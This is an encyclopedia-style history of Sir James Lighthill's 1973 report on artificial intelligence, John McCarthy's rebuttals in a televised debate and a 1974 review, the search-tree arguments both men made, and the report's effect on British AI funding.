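# John McCarthy and the Lighthill report: the 1973 dispute over whether AI had failed

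## Why the Lighthill report was commissioned and what it argued

The Lighthill report is a survey of research in artificial intelligence (AI) by the British applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill. He wrote it in 1972 for the Science Research Council (SRC), then the main public funder of university science in Britain, which published it early in 1973. Lighthill concluded that AI had fallen far short of what its researchers had promised, and that it was not really one field. John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford University and one of the founders of AI, disputed both conclusions, first in a televised debate at the Royal Institution in London in 1973 and then in a review published in 1974. Many writers consider the report a major cause of the years of reduced funding that followed for AI in Britain, later called an "AI winter".

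### Edinburgh, the SRC and the choice of Lighthill

Most British AI research in the early 1970s took place at the universities of Edinburgh and Sussex. The Edinburgh group began in a flat in 1963 under Donald Michie, a wartime codebreaker at Bletchley Park who was by then Reader in Surgical Science. In 1966 a large Science Research Council grant paid for a Department of Machine Intelligence and Perception, and Michie persuaded the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins to join him from Cambridge. *A Short History of the Early Years of Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh* (Williams, Galanos and Yang, 2024) lists Edinburgh among the few places in the world then working on AI, along with Stanford, MIT and Carnegie Mellon.

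The three men disagreed about what AI was for. Michie wanted design principles for intelligent robots, while Gregory and Longuet-Higgins wanted computer models that would help explain how people think. Howe, who was there and took over Gregory's group when Gregory left for Bristol in 1970, writes in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (2007) that such disagreements marred the collaboration from the outset. Gregory had also done much of the department's routine administration. According to Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, there was friction over who should take over this work, and competition for computer time made things worse.

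Computers were also a problem between the universities and the SRC. Most American AI researchers used the Digital Equipment Corporation's PDP-10, and Edinburgh and Sussex were pressing for money to buy expensive American hardware. Michie and Stuart Sutherland, a professor of experimental psychology at Sussex, explained why in their comments on the report, which the SRC printed alongside it in Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). They mainly wanted the software, because a British group without a PDP-10 could not run the programs and programming languages coming out of the big American laboratories. Sutherland thought no group in Britain would get far without one. Michie conceded it was embarrassing to have to import the machines.

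Sources give different reasons for the SRC's review, which could all easily be true. The official reason, given in Lighthill's *Artificial Intelligence* (1972), was that the Council was receiving more and more applications for AI research, across several disciplines, and its chairman wanted an independent view from someone outside the field. Howe says more bluntly that the SRC had heard about the quarrels at Edinburgh and reacted by inviting Lighthill. Bushell adds that the Council worried about the cost of American computers and about whether British AI research was delivering the promised results.

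Brian Flowers, chairman of the Science Research Council (SRC), wrote to Lighthill on 20 September 1971. The historian Jon Agar studied Lighthill's private papers and concludes in *What is science for?* (2020) that the SRC gave this apparently independent review a steer before it began. Bushell, drawing on Agar's work, calls it quite a strong steer about what the report was expected to find.

But the choice of reviewer may have mattered more than the steer. Lighthill held the Lucasian chair of applied mathematics at Cambridge and was known for his work in fluid dynamics. His 1952 paper on the sound generated by moving air launched the field of aeroacoustics, and he delayed its publication for sixteen months to rewrite it for designers of aircraft engines. He later directed the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre. Agar finds that throughout his career Lighthill held that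 the best research stays closely tied to practical problems. That belief made him likely to be hard on research that served neither industry nor biology.

Lighthill described the report as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to people. Agar found in the papers a later estimate of his expenses, which came to 39 whole days at £12.60 a day. The published text is dated July 1972 and omits all his specific comments on British research, so the public did not see what he had told the SRC about particular groups.

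### Search trees and the combinatorial explosion

Lighthill's main technical argument concerns the combinatorial explosion, which is easiest to see in chess. A program choosing a move can consider each legal move, each reply, each answer to that reply, and so on. These sequences form a search tree that branches at every position. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking 4 moves ahead (counting each player's turn as one move) means examining 35⁴ lines of play, or about 1.5 million. Looking 8 moves ahead means examining 35⁸ lines, or about 2.25 trillion.

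So doubling the depth multiplies the work by 1.5 million. A computer that checked a million lines per second would need a second and a half for the first search and 26 days for the second. Faster hardware helps little. A machine ten times as fast could not search one move deeper in the same time, because each extra move multiplies the work by 35.

Lighthill had in mind a broader version of the problem, in which a program with a large store of knowledge must find which pieces to combine. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the store. Ten facts have 1,024 possible subsets, and twenty have more than a million.

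The standard remedy in AI was the heuristic, a rule that cuts down the search without guaranteeing the best answer. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist who also commented on the report, gave the example of traveling from Cambridge to Edinburgh by going first to London. That is not always the best route, but it saves considering all the others. Lighthill used the word differently. He called a program heuristic if it stored a large amount of human knowledge about the kind of problem it had to solve.

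### Lighthill's case against AI as a field

Lighthill divided AI research according to its long-term aims. Category A, "Advanced Automation", covered attempts to replace people with machines at specific tasks, such as reading handwriting, translating between languages, assembling products or proving theorems. Category C, the computer-based study of the central nervous system, covered models of brain and mind that scientists could test against experimental data. These ranged from neural networks representing part of the cerebellum to theories of how people use language. Lighthill considered both aims clear and worth pursuing. He also thought they had little to do with each other, since automation was closest to computer science and control engineering, and brain modelling to neurobiology and psychology.

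Lighthill's argument then depended on category B, the supposed bridge between categories A and C, which he named "Building Robots". By "robot" he meant any automatic device that mimicked some human functions without replacing people at useful work, including chess programs and programs that reasoned about toy blocks. He thought such work was justified mainly by what it could contribute to the other two categories. If it contributed little, AI was two respectable bodies of research with no good reason to share a name, a department or a budget.

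This argument is powerful for anyone who accepts that category B has no aim of its own. Sutherland, Michie and McCarthy all rejected that premise and regarded much of the work as basic research into intelligence. Michie was in an awkward position because he had divided the field in a similar way himself. In a 1964 survey for the SRC, he pictured it as a dumbbell, with automation at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. The two schemes are so similar that Agar thinks Lighthill must have taken his from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

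Lighthill concluded that no part of AI had produced the "major impact" that its researchers were promising when they entered the field around 1950 and 1960. He considered the mixture of solid results and failed hopes in categories A and C typical of science, but he found a much deeper discouragement in category B. He thought it fair to hold researchers to their early forecasts because some were still making new ones. Respected scientists had written to him in 1972 that the 1980s might bring an all-purpose intelligence with knowledge on a human scale, and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000.

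Lighthill, a mathematician, argued that one general cause of the disappointments was researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion. Methods that worked on small problems became unworkable on large ones, and no foreseeable computer would be powerful enough to change that.

Lighthill thought the programs that succeeded did so by using detailed human knowledge of a narrow subject. His best example was DENDRAL, a program that took data from a mass spectrometer and listed the molecular structures that could have produced it, with the most plausible first. He credited its success to its makers' careful study of how chemical structure affects mass spectra. This weakened the hope for general methods, because if each subject needs its own hand-built knowledge, success in chemistry does little to help a program plan a journey. He also thought it undermined the stronger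 claims for machine intelligence, because the knowledge had come from people.

As evidence, Lighthill wrote that speech recognition worked only for very small vocabularies, and that programs that improved by listening to more speakers seemed feasible only for something like the ten digits. He called the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech "wholly wasted". He added that printed characters had been surprisingly difficult to recognise and that handwriting seemed "completely out of reach". Conventional engineering, by contrast, had done very well without AI. British regulators had just certified an automatic landing system for aircraft after demanding a failure rate below one in ten million.

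Machine translation was the most notorious failure and probably Lighthill's best-supported example, since the US National Academy of Sciences had reviewed the work in 1966 and found that enormous sums had produced very little of use. Lighthill saw no prospect of a quick recovery, because recent research suggested that a program could handle language only if it had very detailed knowledge of the subject under discussion. This made a translator versatile enough to sell seem unlikely.

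Optimism about theorem proving in the 1950s and early 1960s rested on results in mathematical logic. Logicians had shown that a mechanical procedure can in principle find a proof of any valid statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language for reasoning about objects and their properties. In practice, the number of possible steps grew so quickly that it cancelled out the gains from faster computers. Lighthill reported that the people most involved now acknowledged this and had turned to heuristic methods.

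Lighthill was even more pessimistic about robots in the ordinary sense. In his account, programs needed a lot of computer time just to distinguish everyday objects of very different shapes against a fairly clean background. Getting a mechanical hand to work with a camera was very difficult, even at a level of coordination he compared to what an octopus can learn. Some researchers had therefore dropped the hardware and worked on problem solving in abstract settings, such as a simulated table-top. But these programs succeeded only when researchers supplied substantial knowledge of the particular problem, and general problem-solving programs had always disappointed.

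Lighthill considered chess a fair test because the game has too many positions for a computer's greater speed alone to settle the matter, and because computer manufacturers had put considerable resources into winning. After about twenty-five years, the best programs played at "experienced amateur" standard, roughly that of an English county club player, and masters beat them easily. He also argued that "the intelligence contribution is human" in these programs. A chess program scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function, a formula that adds up weighted features of the position. People chose the features and weights, while the computer looked a few moves ahead and picked the line with the best score.

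Despite its criticisms, the report credited AI with programming languages that had proved invaluable elsewhere. Lighthill also thought computer models had helped psychologists throw out theories that could not be made to work. But he found a general-purpose program that could solve problems over a wide field "as remote as ever."

### Winograd's program and the forecast

Terry Winograd's doctoral thesis at MIT, which appeared in Britain as a book in 1972, seemed to contradict Lighthill. It described SHRDLU, a program that conversed in English about a simulated table-top of blocks. SHRDLU carried out commands to stack the blocks, questioned commands that were ambiguous or impossible, and answered questions about what it had done earlier. By Lighthill's definition it was a robot and belonged in category B, and he admitted that it had succeeded to an extent that builders of hand-eye machines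 had not dreamt of. Some researchers told him it had restored their faith in AI as a unified field.

Lighthill admired the thesis and devoted a postscript to it, but did not change his conclusion. He argued that a large computer with very sophisticated programming was only just sufficient for slow conversation about a handful of blocks, and that some of the techniques worked because that world was so small. The program could resolve an ambiguous sentence by proving theorems about the blocks, but in a wider world such proofs would run into the combinatorial explosion. He conceded that saying "one swallow does not make a summer" was banal, and based his case on the problem of scale.

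Lighthill's scaling argument was serious, but his other argument is harder to accept. He judged that the main value of the thesis was what it taught psychologists about human language, so he credited it chiefly to category C. If category B's successes can be counted under category C, category B will look like a failure almost whatever it produces. Sutherland suspected a similar problem in the report generally, and complained that its definitions were loose enough that Lighthill could be crediting category C with achievements from category B.

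Lighthill then forecast that AI would split over the next twenty-five years. Automation researchers would move closer to control engineers and to particular industries. As a sign of this, he pointed to a new £40 million Japanese programme on factory assembly. He also cited computer-aided design, which had begun as general research and then divided into specialised forms for different industries. Brain modellers would move closer to psychology and neurobiology. Category B would keep missing its larger aims, lose prestige and eventually lose funding, while work on its more useful robots would move into one of the other two fields. He noted that people who had studied the work generally thought it unrealistic to expect, in the 20th century, a general system that could learn or organise itself over a large store of knowledge, and he declined to speculate about anything later.

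Lighthill's prediction that the field would lose funding could be self-fulfilling, at least in Britain, because he made it in a report to the main funder, the SRC. He acknowledged that the SRC's decisions could strongly influence the field's future there.

### Support for the report and objections to its method

Two of the four scientists who commented alongside the report broadly agreed with it. One of them, Needham, accepted its conclusions and also argued against crediting category B with its side effects, because many of the programming ideas that its defenders claimed for AI had come from elsewhere. For example, Sutherland had described the idea that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before starting on its meaning as a recent insight from AI. Needham had first met that idea sixteen years earlier, and it was not new then.

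Needham thought "Artificial Intelligence" a "rather pernicious label" for a very mixed group of activities. However, he did not want the SRC to stop supporting the work, and said it would be disastrous to conclude that AI was simply a bad thing. He also conceded that work in category B had produced at least one general principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael. It guarantees that a search guided by estimates of the remaining distance will find the shortest path as long as the estimates are never too high. Needham doubted that there were many more general principles to find.

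Longuet-Higgins praised Lighthill for asking whether each project was technology or science. He thought technological projects should face the usual questions about cost and chance of success, and that the main scientific value of AI lay in what it revealed about human thought. His stated reservation was that Lighthill seemed to care more about the brain's hardware than its software. He compared this to studying a computer's circuits, which will not explain what its programs do. He expected the most valuable work for some time to be programs that expressed theories of language, vision and other mental abilities, and he proposed the name "cognitive science" for this research.

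Longuet-Higgins largely supported Lighthill, but his comment ends with sympathy for Sutherland's view that category B contained basic research worth doing, so Bushell slightly overstates his position in describing him as firmly on Lighthill's side. Longuet-Higgins and Needham were both among the outside experts on a list in Lighthill's papers, so the report may have drawn on their opinions before they endorsed it.

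Critics of the report objected to Lighthill's method as well as his conclusions. He was an outsider who had spent two months on the subject. McCarthy complained in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill listed many authors but referred to no specific papers, and Michie asked why he had not given sources that others could check. McCarthy slightly overstated the point, since Lighthill cited Winograd's thesis by title and mentioned the 1966 translation review. But most of Lighthill's statements about what researchers felt or had found have no reference. Sutherland also objected to a passage in which Lighthill speculated that men build robots to compensate for being unable to bear children, though Lighthill warned that the idea was highly uncertain. Sutherland replied that such motives have no bearing on whether the research is any good.

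Michie's most damaging complaint was that Lighthill had read the work of five leading American researchers but had never asked for their opinions. Lighthill listed the five, McCarthy, Marvin Minsky of MIT, Nilsson, Raphael and J. A. Robinson, among some fifty people whose published work, letters or conversation had helped him. He could therefore have included them for their publications alone, and the outside contacts Agar names from the inquiry's records all worked in Britain. Michie also implied that Lighthill had visited Edinburgh without asking to see its experimental robots.

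Whom Lighthill talked to matters more for some of his claims than for others. It does not affect the arithmetic of search trees, and a national academy had already documented the failure of machine translation. His statement that reports from robot laboratories around the world were "all disenchanting" is much weaker. Michie estimated that the American research effort was at least twenty times the size of Britain's, and Sutherland wrote that a visit to MIT would soon dispel any impression that the people there had lost heart.

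## McCarthy's answer in the 1973 debate and the 1974 review

McCarthy answered Lighthill on television before doing so in print. Their debate was part of *Controversy*, a series made by the BBC and the Royal Institution, a London body known for its public science lectures. Rupert Cole, a curator at the Science Museum, counts 29 programmes between 1971 and 1975, on subjects such as nuclear power and racial differences in IQ tests. In each one a speaker defended a contentious thesis in the Institution's lecture theatre, usually against four to six opponents, and the audience could then question them. Cole considers it new for a science programme to show scientists disagreeing face to face.

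Lighthill's programme was called *The General-Purpose Robot is a Mirage*, which was also his thesis. According to the programme listing, he strongly doubted that even the largest computers could give robots anything like human intelligence. He debated Michie, Gregory and McCarthy before an invited audience. The chemist Sir George Porter, the Institution's director, chaired the debate.

The date of the debate is uncertain. Some accounts give 9 May 1973, but Austin Tate, who prepared Edinburgh University's copy of the recording, dates the programme to June in AIAI's *BBC TV* (2017). Both could be right if the debate was filmed in May and broadcast in June. However, McCarthy's notes for the debate are in a computer file dated 22 June, which suggests either that filming took place later than 9 May or that he saved the file again after the debate.

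### The debate

Di Tomaso (2021), in *How to fail and be successful*, compares the programme to a courtroom drama. Lighthill stood at a lectern on a raised platform and spent the first half repeating the report's main criticisms, while his opponents sat below him. Di Tomaso thinks the defence looked weak, and that only McCarthy maintained that the research was sound and that machine intelligence was achievable in a manageable time. However, Di Tomaso is unreliable on details. He wrongly says that Gregory was still working at Edinburgh and that the programme was live, when the BBC edited it.

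The three opponents also had different things at stake. Michie's Edinburgh group depended on the SRC. In *Brain boxes*, Bushell (2025) describes Michie's written reply to the report as an impassioned defence of the group's work. Gregory's laboratory at Bristol had money from the Medical Research Council, and his interests were close to category C, which Lighthill supported. McCarthy worked in California, and the SRC had no say over his budget.

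McCarthy's plan for the debate, *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973), defined AI as the study of "intellectual mechanisms", apart from their applications and from how people or animals realise them. He did not plan to defend the general-purpose robot. He thought that showing there were real questions about intellectual mechanisms, and that experiments could help answer them, should be enough to refute Lighthill. His examples included searching a tree of possibilities, learning, and representing information about a scene, the laws of motion or someone's state of mind.

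McCarthy could accept that a general-purpose robot was a long way off and still think Lighthill was wrong. He wrote in the outline that making machines as intelligent as people might take a long time, and asked why anyone should say the field had failed after 25 years. This is a reasonable reply to a charge of failure, but a funder could not use it to tell whether a field was progressing slowly or had no hope of success.

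McCarthy also prepared some jokes. Lighthill had speculated about the psychological reasons why men build robots, and McCarthy noted that it might be more fruitful to psychoanalyse the decision to have a hydrodynamicist analyse AI. He also planned to ask whether Lighthill would advocate doing genetics on elephants. The question related to a remark he credited to the Soviet computer scientist Kronrod, that chess is the *Drosophila* of artificial intelligence. Geneticists study the fruit fly *Drosophila* because it is cheap to keep and breeds quickly, not because they expect the flies themselves to be useful.

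### Turbulence

The exchange McCarthy remembered best was not broadcast. He described it in *Lessons from the Lighthill Flap* (McCarthy, 1990), a response to *Lighthill 17 years on* (1990), in which Martin Lam, a former civil servant, looked back at the report. Lighthill had argued that category B, the supposed bridge between automation and brain research, would have had more practical success by then if it were any good. McCarthy recalled trying to counter this with an example from Lighthill's own field, pointing out that physicists had studied turbulence (the irregular, swirling motion of fluids) for 100 years without fully understanding it. Lighthill replied that it was time to give up on turbulence, and McCarthy was "completely floored".

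McCarthy told the same story in his review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book edited by Brian Bloomfield, but added that maybe Lighthill didn't mean it. A letter he wrote much nearer the time gives a milder version. Writing to the BBC producer Dominic Flessati in the first week of January 1974 (he typed 1973 by mistake), McCarthy (1974) recalled Lighthill's view that hydrodynamics was "to some extent played out", which is much weaker than telling physicists to stop. McCarthy may have been remembering two separate remarks, or one that became stronger as he retold it. Both of the later accounts also put the debate in the wrong year, 1974.

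McCarthy also wrote in the letter that the editing was fair and that the finished tape represented what the speakers had said. His one minor complaint was that the BBC had kept his line about not identifying AI with his own career, which he meant as a dig at Lighthill's remark about hydrodynamics, but had cut the remark itself. Scientists who knew more about physics than about AI could have used that remark to judge how seriously to take Lighthill's pessimism.

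McCarthy had a point, since hydrodynamicists kept working and, by his account, had made considerable advances by 1990. But the remark also helps Lighthill a little, because if he was ready to write off part of his own subject, he was not holding AI to a special standard.

### The subject missing from Lighthill's categories

McCarthy set out his case more fully in a six-page review in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1974, which the journal had requested, according to a note on his March 1974 draft. His main objection was that Lighthill's categories left out the study of how information and problem solving are structured, regardless of the application or the solver. McCarthy held that this study was, or should be, AI's main scientific activity. For example, a program that stacks toy blocks might teach researchers something about planning even if it were useless in a factory and quite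 unlike a brain.

McCarthy was not entirely fair to Lighthill here. He wrote that Lighthill thought category B worthwhile "only in so far as" it contributed to the other two, but Lighthill's word was "primarily". He also put computer chess in category A, advanced automation, although Lighthill had treated chess programs as robots in category B. McCarthy's objection still holds despite these errors, because none of Lighthill's three categories is aimed at a general science of problem solving.

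The central question is whether there can be such a science. Lighthill had noticed that pattern recognition, learning and generalising from examples appeared in both A and C. He thought the shared terms might exaggerate the overlap, because making a machine do something useful need not be like finding out how a brain does it. McCarthy argued that how to solve a problem depends more on the kind of problem than on the solver. Chess seems to require looking ahead, whether the player is a person or a computer. Any solver with a lot of past experience has to pick out the parts relevant to the current problem and split big problems into smaller ones it can consider separately. People, animals and machines also face the same physical world, in which objects move and actions have partly predictable effects.

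If McCarthy was right, lessons from one solver should carry over to others, and category B had a subject of its own. His examples make this plausible but don't prove it. A person and a program may both look ahead in chess but do it so differently that we learn little about one by studying the other.

Sutherland had made a similar objection in his comments on the report, where he proposed that B should stand for "Basic". The new name would change how the work was judged, because few people expect basic research to pay off in neighbouring fields within a fixed time. Michie defended experimental robotics by comparing it to the use of wind tunnels, which engineers build to learn how air flows around a wing so that they can apply what they learn to real aircraft. This was a good comparison to put to Lighthill, a former director of the Royal Aircraft Establishment, but it assumes that results from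 table-top worlds transfer to larger ones as wind-tunnel results transfer to aircraft, and Lighthill thought they would not.

McCarthy also thought Lighthill had exaggerated how little AI had given to other fields. He mentioned LISP, a programming language developed for AI that physicists and others had found useful, and time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. But he admitted, much as Needham had, that these ideas were not specific to AI and that people might have developed them without it. He made an exception for DENDRAL, the program that worked out chemical structures, because that research had always been distinctively AI.

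McCarthy claimed only a small contribution from AI to neurophysiology, where it had mostly shown that certain proposed mechanisms would not work. He thought it had influenced psychology more. Behaviourists had allowed only connections between things an observer could measure from outside. Psychologists were now building models with complex internal data structures, because these could produce behaviour that behaviourist models could not.

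### Chess programs, aircraft landing and hand-fed knowledge

McCarthy's best example of the value of experiment was a mistake in the report. Lighthill had written that the human knowledge in a chess program lay in its evaluation function, the formula that scores a position. McCarthy called this plausible and said that the first chess programmers had assumed it too. Running the programs showed that their blunders usually came from failing to examine an important line of play, and less often from misjudging the position at the end of one. The procedures that chose which lines to examine therefore mattered more than the formula, and newer programs often had simpler formulas than the early ones.

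This is good evidence that experiments with an apparently useless program can correct a reasonable belief. It is weaker evidence against Lighthill's wider claim that the intelligence in a chess program comes from people, because people wrote the selection procedures too.

On automatic landing, McCarthy agreed that nobody would use AI methods for the system that British regulators had certified. But he thought this was a poor test of AI because the system avoided the hard part of the problem. Radio signals gave the aircraft's exact position relative to a straight runway, and someone had guaranteed that the runway was clear. AI would be needed if the aircraft had to find an unprepared dirt strip by sight, tell it apart from the roads, and watch for cows and potholes. His objection showed that the comparison was unfair, but he did not claim that AI was close to doing this, and he said it was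 not nearly ready for the still harder problem of driving a car.

Lighthill was also disappointed that programs succeeded only when people supplied them with detailed knowledge. McCarthy replied that Lighthill had missed how difficult it was to supply that knowledge. Before a program can use a fact, someone must find a way to represent it in the computer, and much of AI's research and internal controversy was about how to do this. Most researchers thought they needed to make more progress on representation before machines could acquire much knowledge for themselves.

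This is a fairly strong reply to the complaint that the programs were cheating, but a weaker one to Lighthill's worry about generality. Only a general way of representing knowledge would settle that worry, and McCarthy admitted later in the review that no fully general one was available yet.

McCarthy was also not much troubled by the modest level of chess programs, although he had bet £250 that they would improve by 1978. He saw no way to set a date after which failure at chess should count against AI as a whole.

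### The combinatorial explosion and alpha-beta pruning

McCarthy responded to Lighthill's charge about the combinatorial explosion by saying that AI researchers had recognised the problem from the beginning, and that heuristics existed to reduce it. But he regretted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics for theorem proving.

Chess is a good test of this answer. With 35 legal moves at every turn, a full search 8 moves ahead covers about 2.25 trillion lines of play. Chess programs of the period could skip most of them with a method called alpha-beta pruning, which McCarthy did not mention in the review. Suppose a program has found one move that at least keeps the game level. It then tries a second move and finds that the first reply it considers wins a rook for the opponent. It can reject the second move without looking at the other 34 replies, because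 that one reply already makes the move worse than the first.

Alpha-beta pruning always finds a move as good as the one a full search to the same depth would find, so it is not a heuristic. The amount of work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves, and is greatest when the program always happens to try the strongest move first.

In a search 8 moves deep, each side has four turns. In the best case, to show that its chosen move is at least as good as its score, the program needs only one move at each of its own turns but must check all 35 replies at each of the opponent's, which makes 35⁴ lines. To show that no other move does better, it must check all 35 of its own moves at each turn but needs only one good reply to each, which makes another 35⁴. The two sets share one line, so the total is 2 × 35⁴ − 1, or about 3 million. At a million lines per second, the search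 takes 3 seconds instead of 26 days.

But the growth is still exponential. Looking 16 moves ahead means examining at least 4.5 trillion lines, which would take the same computer 52 days. At best, pruning roughly doubles how far ahead a program can look in a given time. Real programs save less because they rely on heuristics to guess which moves are strongest.

McCarthy was therefore right that the combinatorial explosion was no surprise to AI researchers and that they had powerful ways to reduce it, although Lighthill was right that it did not go away. Both men thought it was impossible for a program to search everything, but they disagreed about whether researchers would keep finding better ways to decide what to search.

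### McCarthy's concessions

McCarthy called the last part of his review "Did We Deserve It?" He thought that Lighthill's attack on AI had failed, but that AI research still had some major deficiencies.

He named the first one the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone gets a computer to do something no computer has done before and publishes a paper saying so, often without coherently explaining how the program works. For example, an AI newsletter had printed the games from a computer chess tournament as though the players were people, whose thinking nobody could inspect. McCarthy wanted to know why a program had missed the right move, what kind of position had caused the error, and how a later program might recognise it. In his notes for the debate he had called this the biggest weakness in current AI research. This was a serious admission, because he justified AI's experiments by what they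 revealed about intellectual mechanisms, and this kind of work revealed very little.

Another fault was to work only on theories that researchers could already express mathematically. Control theory and statistical decision theory had good theorems but turned out to have little relevance to AI. In McCarthy's view, decision theory had even done some harm. Because it was useful for sorting signals into classes, people came to think of perception as sorting, but a program that sees also has to describe what is in front of it.

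McCarthy came closest to agreeing with Lighthill about general schemes. He wrote that every so often an AI scientist came up with a scheme that was supposed to handle any problem once the machine had the relevant human knowledge. His examples included GPS, the "General Problem Solver" of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, and PLANNER, a programming language from MIT. In both cases, faith in the scheme had led to published predictions that computers would reach certain levels of performance by certain times. The inventors were wrong about their schemes, so the predictions failed. McCarthy still thought such a scheme would most likely prove adequate one day, but he wished the inventors would be more guarded about their hopes. Lighthill had judged the field by its forecasts. McCarthy did not defend them, and blamed them on particular people and schemes.

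He also conceded that nobody had written a comprehensive review of AI, probably because the field was confused about what its main approaches, achievements and issues were. The admission was awkward because he was replying to a report that doubted whether AI was a single field.

McCarthy then summarised the field's progress. Researchers had tried and tentatively rejected many approaches, including random search. They had found many heuristics for cutting down searches, some of them general, and had made much progress in representing information. Programs could recognise speech and images in many cases, and researchers had made a start on understanding the meaning of ordinary language. Overall, he judged AI "only moderately successful", with solid progress that was perhaps faster than in most social sciences and slower than in many physical sciences.

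## What happened to British AI funding after the report

McCarthy's review appeared in 1974, about a year after Edinburgh lost its best-known robot project. The robot, FREDDY II, could assemble objects from a heap of parts. Michie considered the loss of FREDDY one of the results of Lighthill's report. In a reply to Lam in *Lighthill and Alvey* (1990), a special issue of The Knowledge Engineering Review on the British experience, he dated the end of the project to February 1973 and the report's publication to April. If those dates are right, the printed report came too late to cause the decision, but the text had already circulated privately among government departments.

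Michie also wrote in 1990 that Lighthill had asked to see the robot on his visit to Edinburgh, but did not want anyone to run it or explain it to him. In 1973, Michie had implied that Lighthill never asked to see the robots.

### What lost its funding

The SRC continued to fund AI research in categories A and C separately, which left category B without a sponsor. A researcher who wanted to automate a factory could still apply as an engineer, and one who wanted to model human memory could apply as a psychologist, but someone who wanted to study how any system, human or mechanical, might make plans had no obvious place to apply.

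Michie thought Lighthill had expected people in category B to join existing groups in automation or neuropsychology. According to Michie, most of them went abroad instead, and the most gifted were the most likely to leave because they could find jobs most easily. He called this a mass exodus but did not say how many people left. He was also not a neutral witness, because he had lost his own project.

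Edinburgh University reorganised its AI research at about the same time, partly for internal reasons. After Gregory left in 1970, it had turned the old department into a School of Artificial Intelligence, with four departments under a steering committee. The quarrels continued, so the University Court appointed a committee under Professor Norman Feather to review the arrangement. According to Howe, Feather's committee reported in 1974 and recommended that Edinburgh keep its AI research but reorganise it. The university replaced the School with a single Department of Artificial Intelligence, headed by the logician Bernard Meltzer. It gave Michie a small separate unit, the Machine Intelligence Research Unit.

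Longuet-Higgins resigned in 1974 and moved to Sussex. His failure to defend the department against Lighthill probably hastened the move, according to Bushell. His departure is a poor example of a funding cut, however, because he had held a Royal Society research professorship since 1968 and kept it until he retired in 1988. He also continued to work on computer vision at Sussex.

The new department's work over the next decade fits the SRC's division of the field fairly well. Howe lists automated reasoning, cognitive modelling, children's learning and the theory of computation. Lighthill had put theorem proving in category A, and cognitive modelling and the study of learning were close to category C. Robotics, which had made Edinburgh famous, is missing from the list and reappears as one of the department's main subjects only in the 1980s. The department began teaching undergraduates in 1974,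 which suggests that the university did not expect the field to close.

### How large were the cuts?

Edinburgh and Sussex were already the two main centres of British AI before Lighthill wrote his report. The common claim that the British government ended support for AI in all but two universities is therefore misleading even if the number is right, and other versions give different numbers. If only two centres kept their support, the field could have lost most of its money or very little.

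No full series of the SRC's spending on AI before and after 1973 seems to exist in print to settle the question. The histories and memoirs rely on general descriptions, which vary with the writer. One of the strongest comes from Alan Bundy, who had joined Edinburgh as a young researcher in 1971. The announcement of his talk, *The Lighthill Report on Artificial Intelligence* (Bundy, 2019), attributes a "drastic reduction in funding" in Britain and around the world to the report. Howe describes a massive loss of confidence among British academics that lasted a decade. Lam, the former civil servant, writes only that the report cast "something of a shadow" over AI as a single field during the 1970s.

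According to Howe, the Edinburgh department had only 4 academic staff when government money returned in 1983. This is very small for what had been one of the world's leading centres, but it overstates the effect of the cuts, because Rod Burstall and Gordon Plotkin had moved to Edinburgh's computer science department in 1979, taking their work on the theory of computation with them, and Michie's unit was separate. Howe does not give a comparable figure for 1973.

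The cuts to British AI funding seem to have been narrower than is usually claimed. Basic AI research, and robotics in particular, lost much of its support for about ten years, but work that could be presented as automation, logic or psychology continued on a modest scale.

### Why support fell

Lam offers the best explanation of how one report could have had so much effect. He had sat on a Research Requirements Board, one of the committees that advised on government spending on applied research, and had done jury service in the same period. He noticed that both groups were reluctant to form a view until somebody expressed a strong one, which the others then gratefully adopted. Lam thinks Lighthill's report worked in the same way, especially on the many people who had not read it and knew only that it was unfavourable to AI. Without it, he thinks, their decisions would have remained somewhat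 random.

Michie's account makes it less likely that the SRC would have cut AI without the report, although Flowers's steer to Lighthill suggests that the SRC already had doubts. In June 1972 the SRC published a review by its Computing Science Committee that named machine intelligence as one of three subjects for increased long-range support. Michie says that Flowers read a draft of this review and then commissioned Lighthill on a personal basis, and that nobody formally referred Lighthill's report to the SRC's governing Council. If so, a draft must have existed by September 1971, when Flowers wrote to Lighthill, which is possible but nine months before the review was published.

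According to Michie, at least one member of the SRC's Council, Sir Eric Eastwood, chief scientist of the General Electric Company, disagreed with Lighthill. If Michie is right, the SRC was divided about AI and Lighthill's report helped the doubters win, so the report mattered more than it would have if the SRC had already made up its mind.

The quarrels at Edinburgh help to explain why the SRC wanted a review and why the university reorganised in 1974. They are a weaker explanation for what followed, because Gregory, Michie and Longuet-Higgins were no longer working together by the end of 1974, yet confidence in AI did not recover for years.

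American funding for AI also fell around 1974. Bundy claims the report caused cuts across the world, but McCarthy blamed the Mansfield Amendment, which required the US Defense Department to support only research with direct military relevance. Congress passed it in 1969, before Lighthill was involved with AI. McCarthy thought it had pushed American laboratories into short-term projects that nobody remembered afterwards. He did not think Lighthill had done much harm "except to the British competitive position." Howe thinks the report also damaged confidence in the United States, though less than in Britain. Howe could be right even if the report was not a main cause of the American cuts.

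Historians have also disagreed about what the report was defending. James Fleck, in *Development and Establishment in Artificial Intelligence* (1982), interpreted it as a defence of established disciplines. That reading fits the report's practical effect, since Lighthill wanted to divide AI's subject matter among control engineering, psychology and neurobiology, all older and better established fields. Agar puts more weight on Lighthill's lifelong belief that research should stay close to practical problems.

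Agar's explanation better accounts for why Lighthill wrote what he did. Lighthill's own discipline had little to gain from the decline of AI, and his reported remarks about hydrodynamics suggest that he was critical of established subjects too. Fleck's explanation may better account for why other scientists accepted the report so readily. People in older fields could agree with Lighthill without sharing his views on applied research, because his conclusions did not threaten their own subjects.

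### The Alvey Programme

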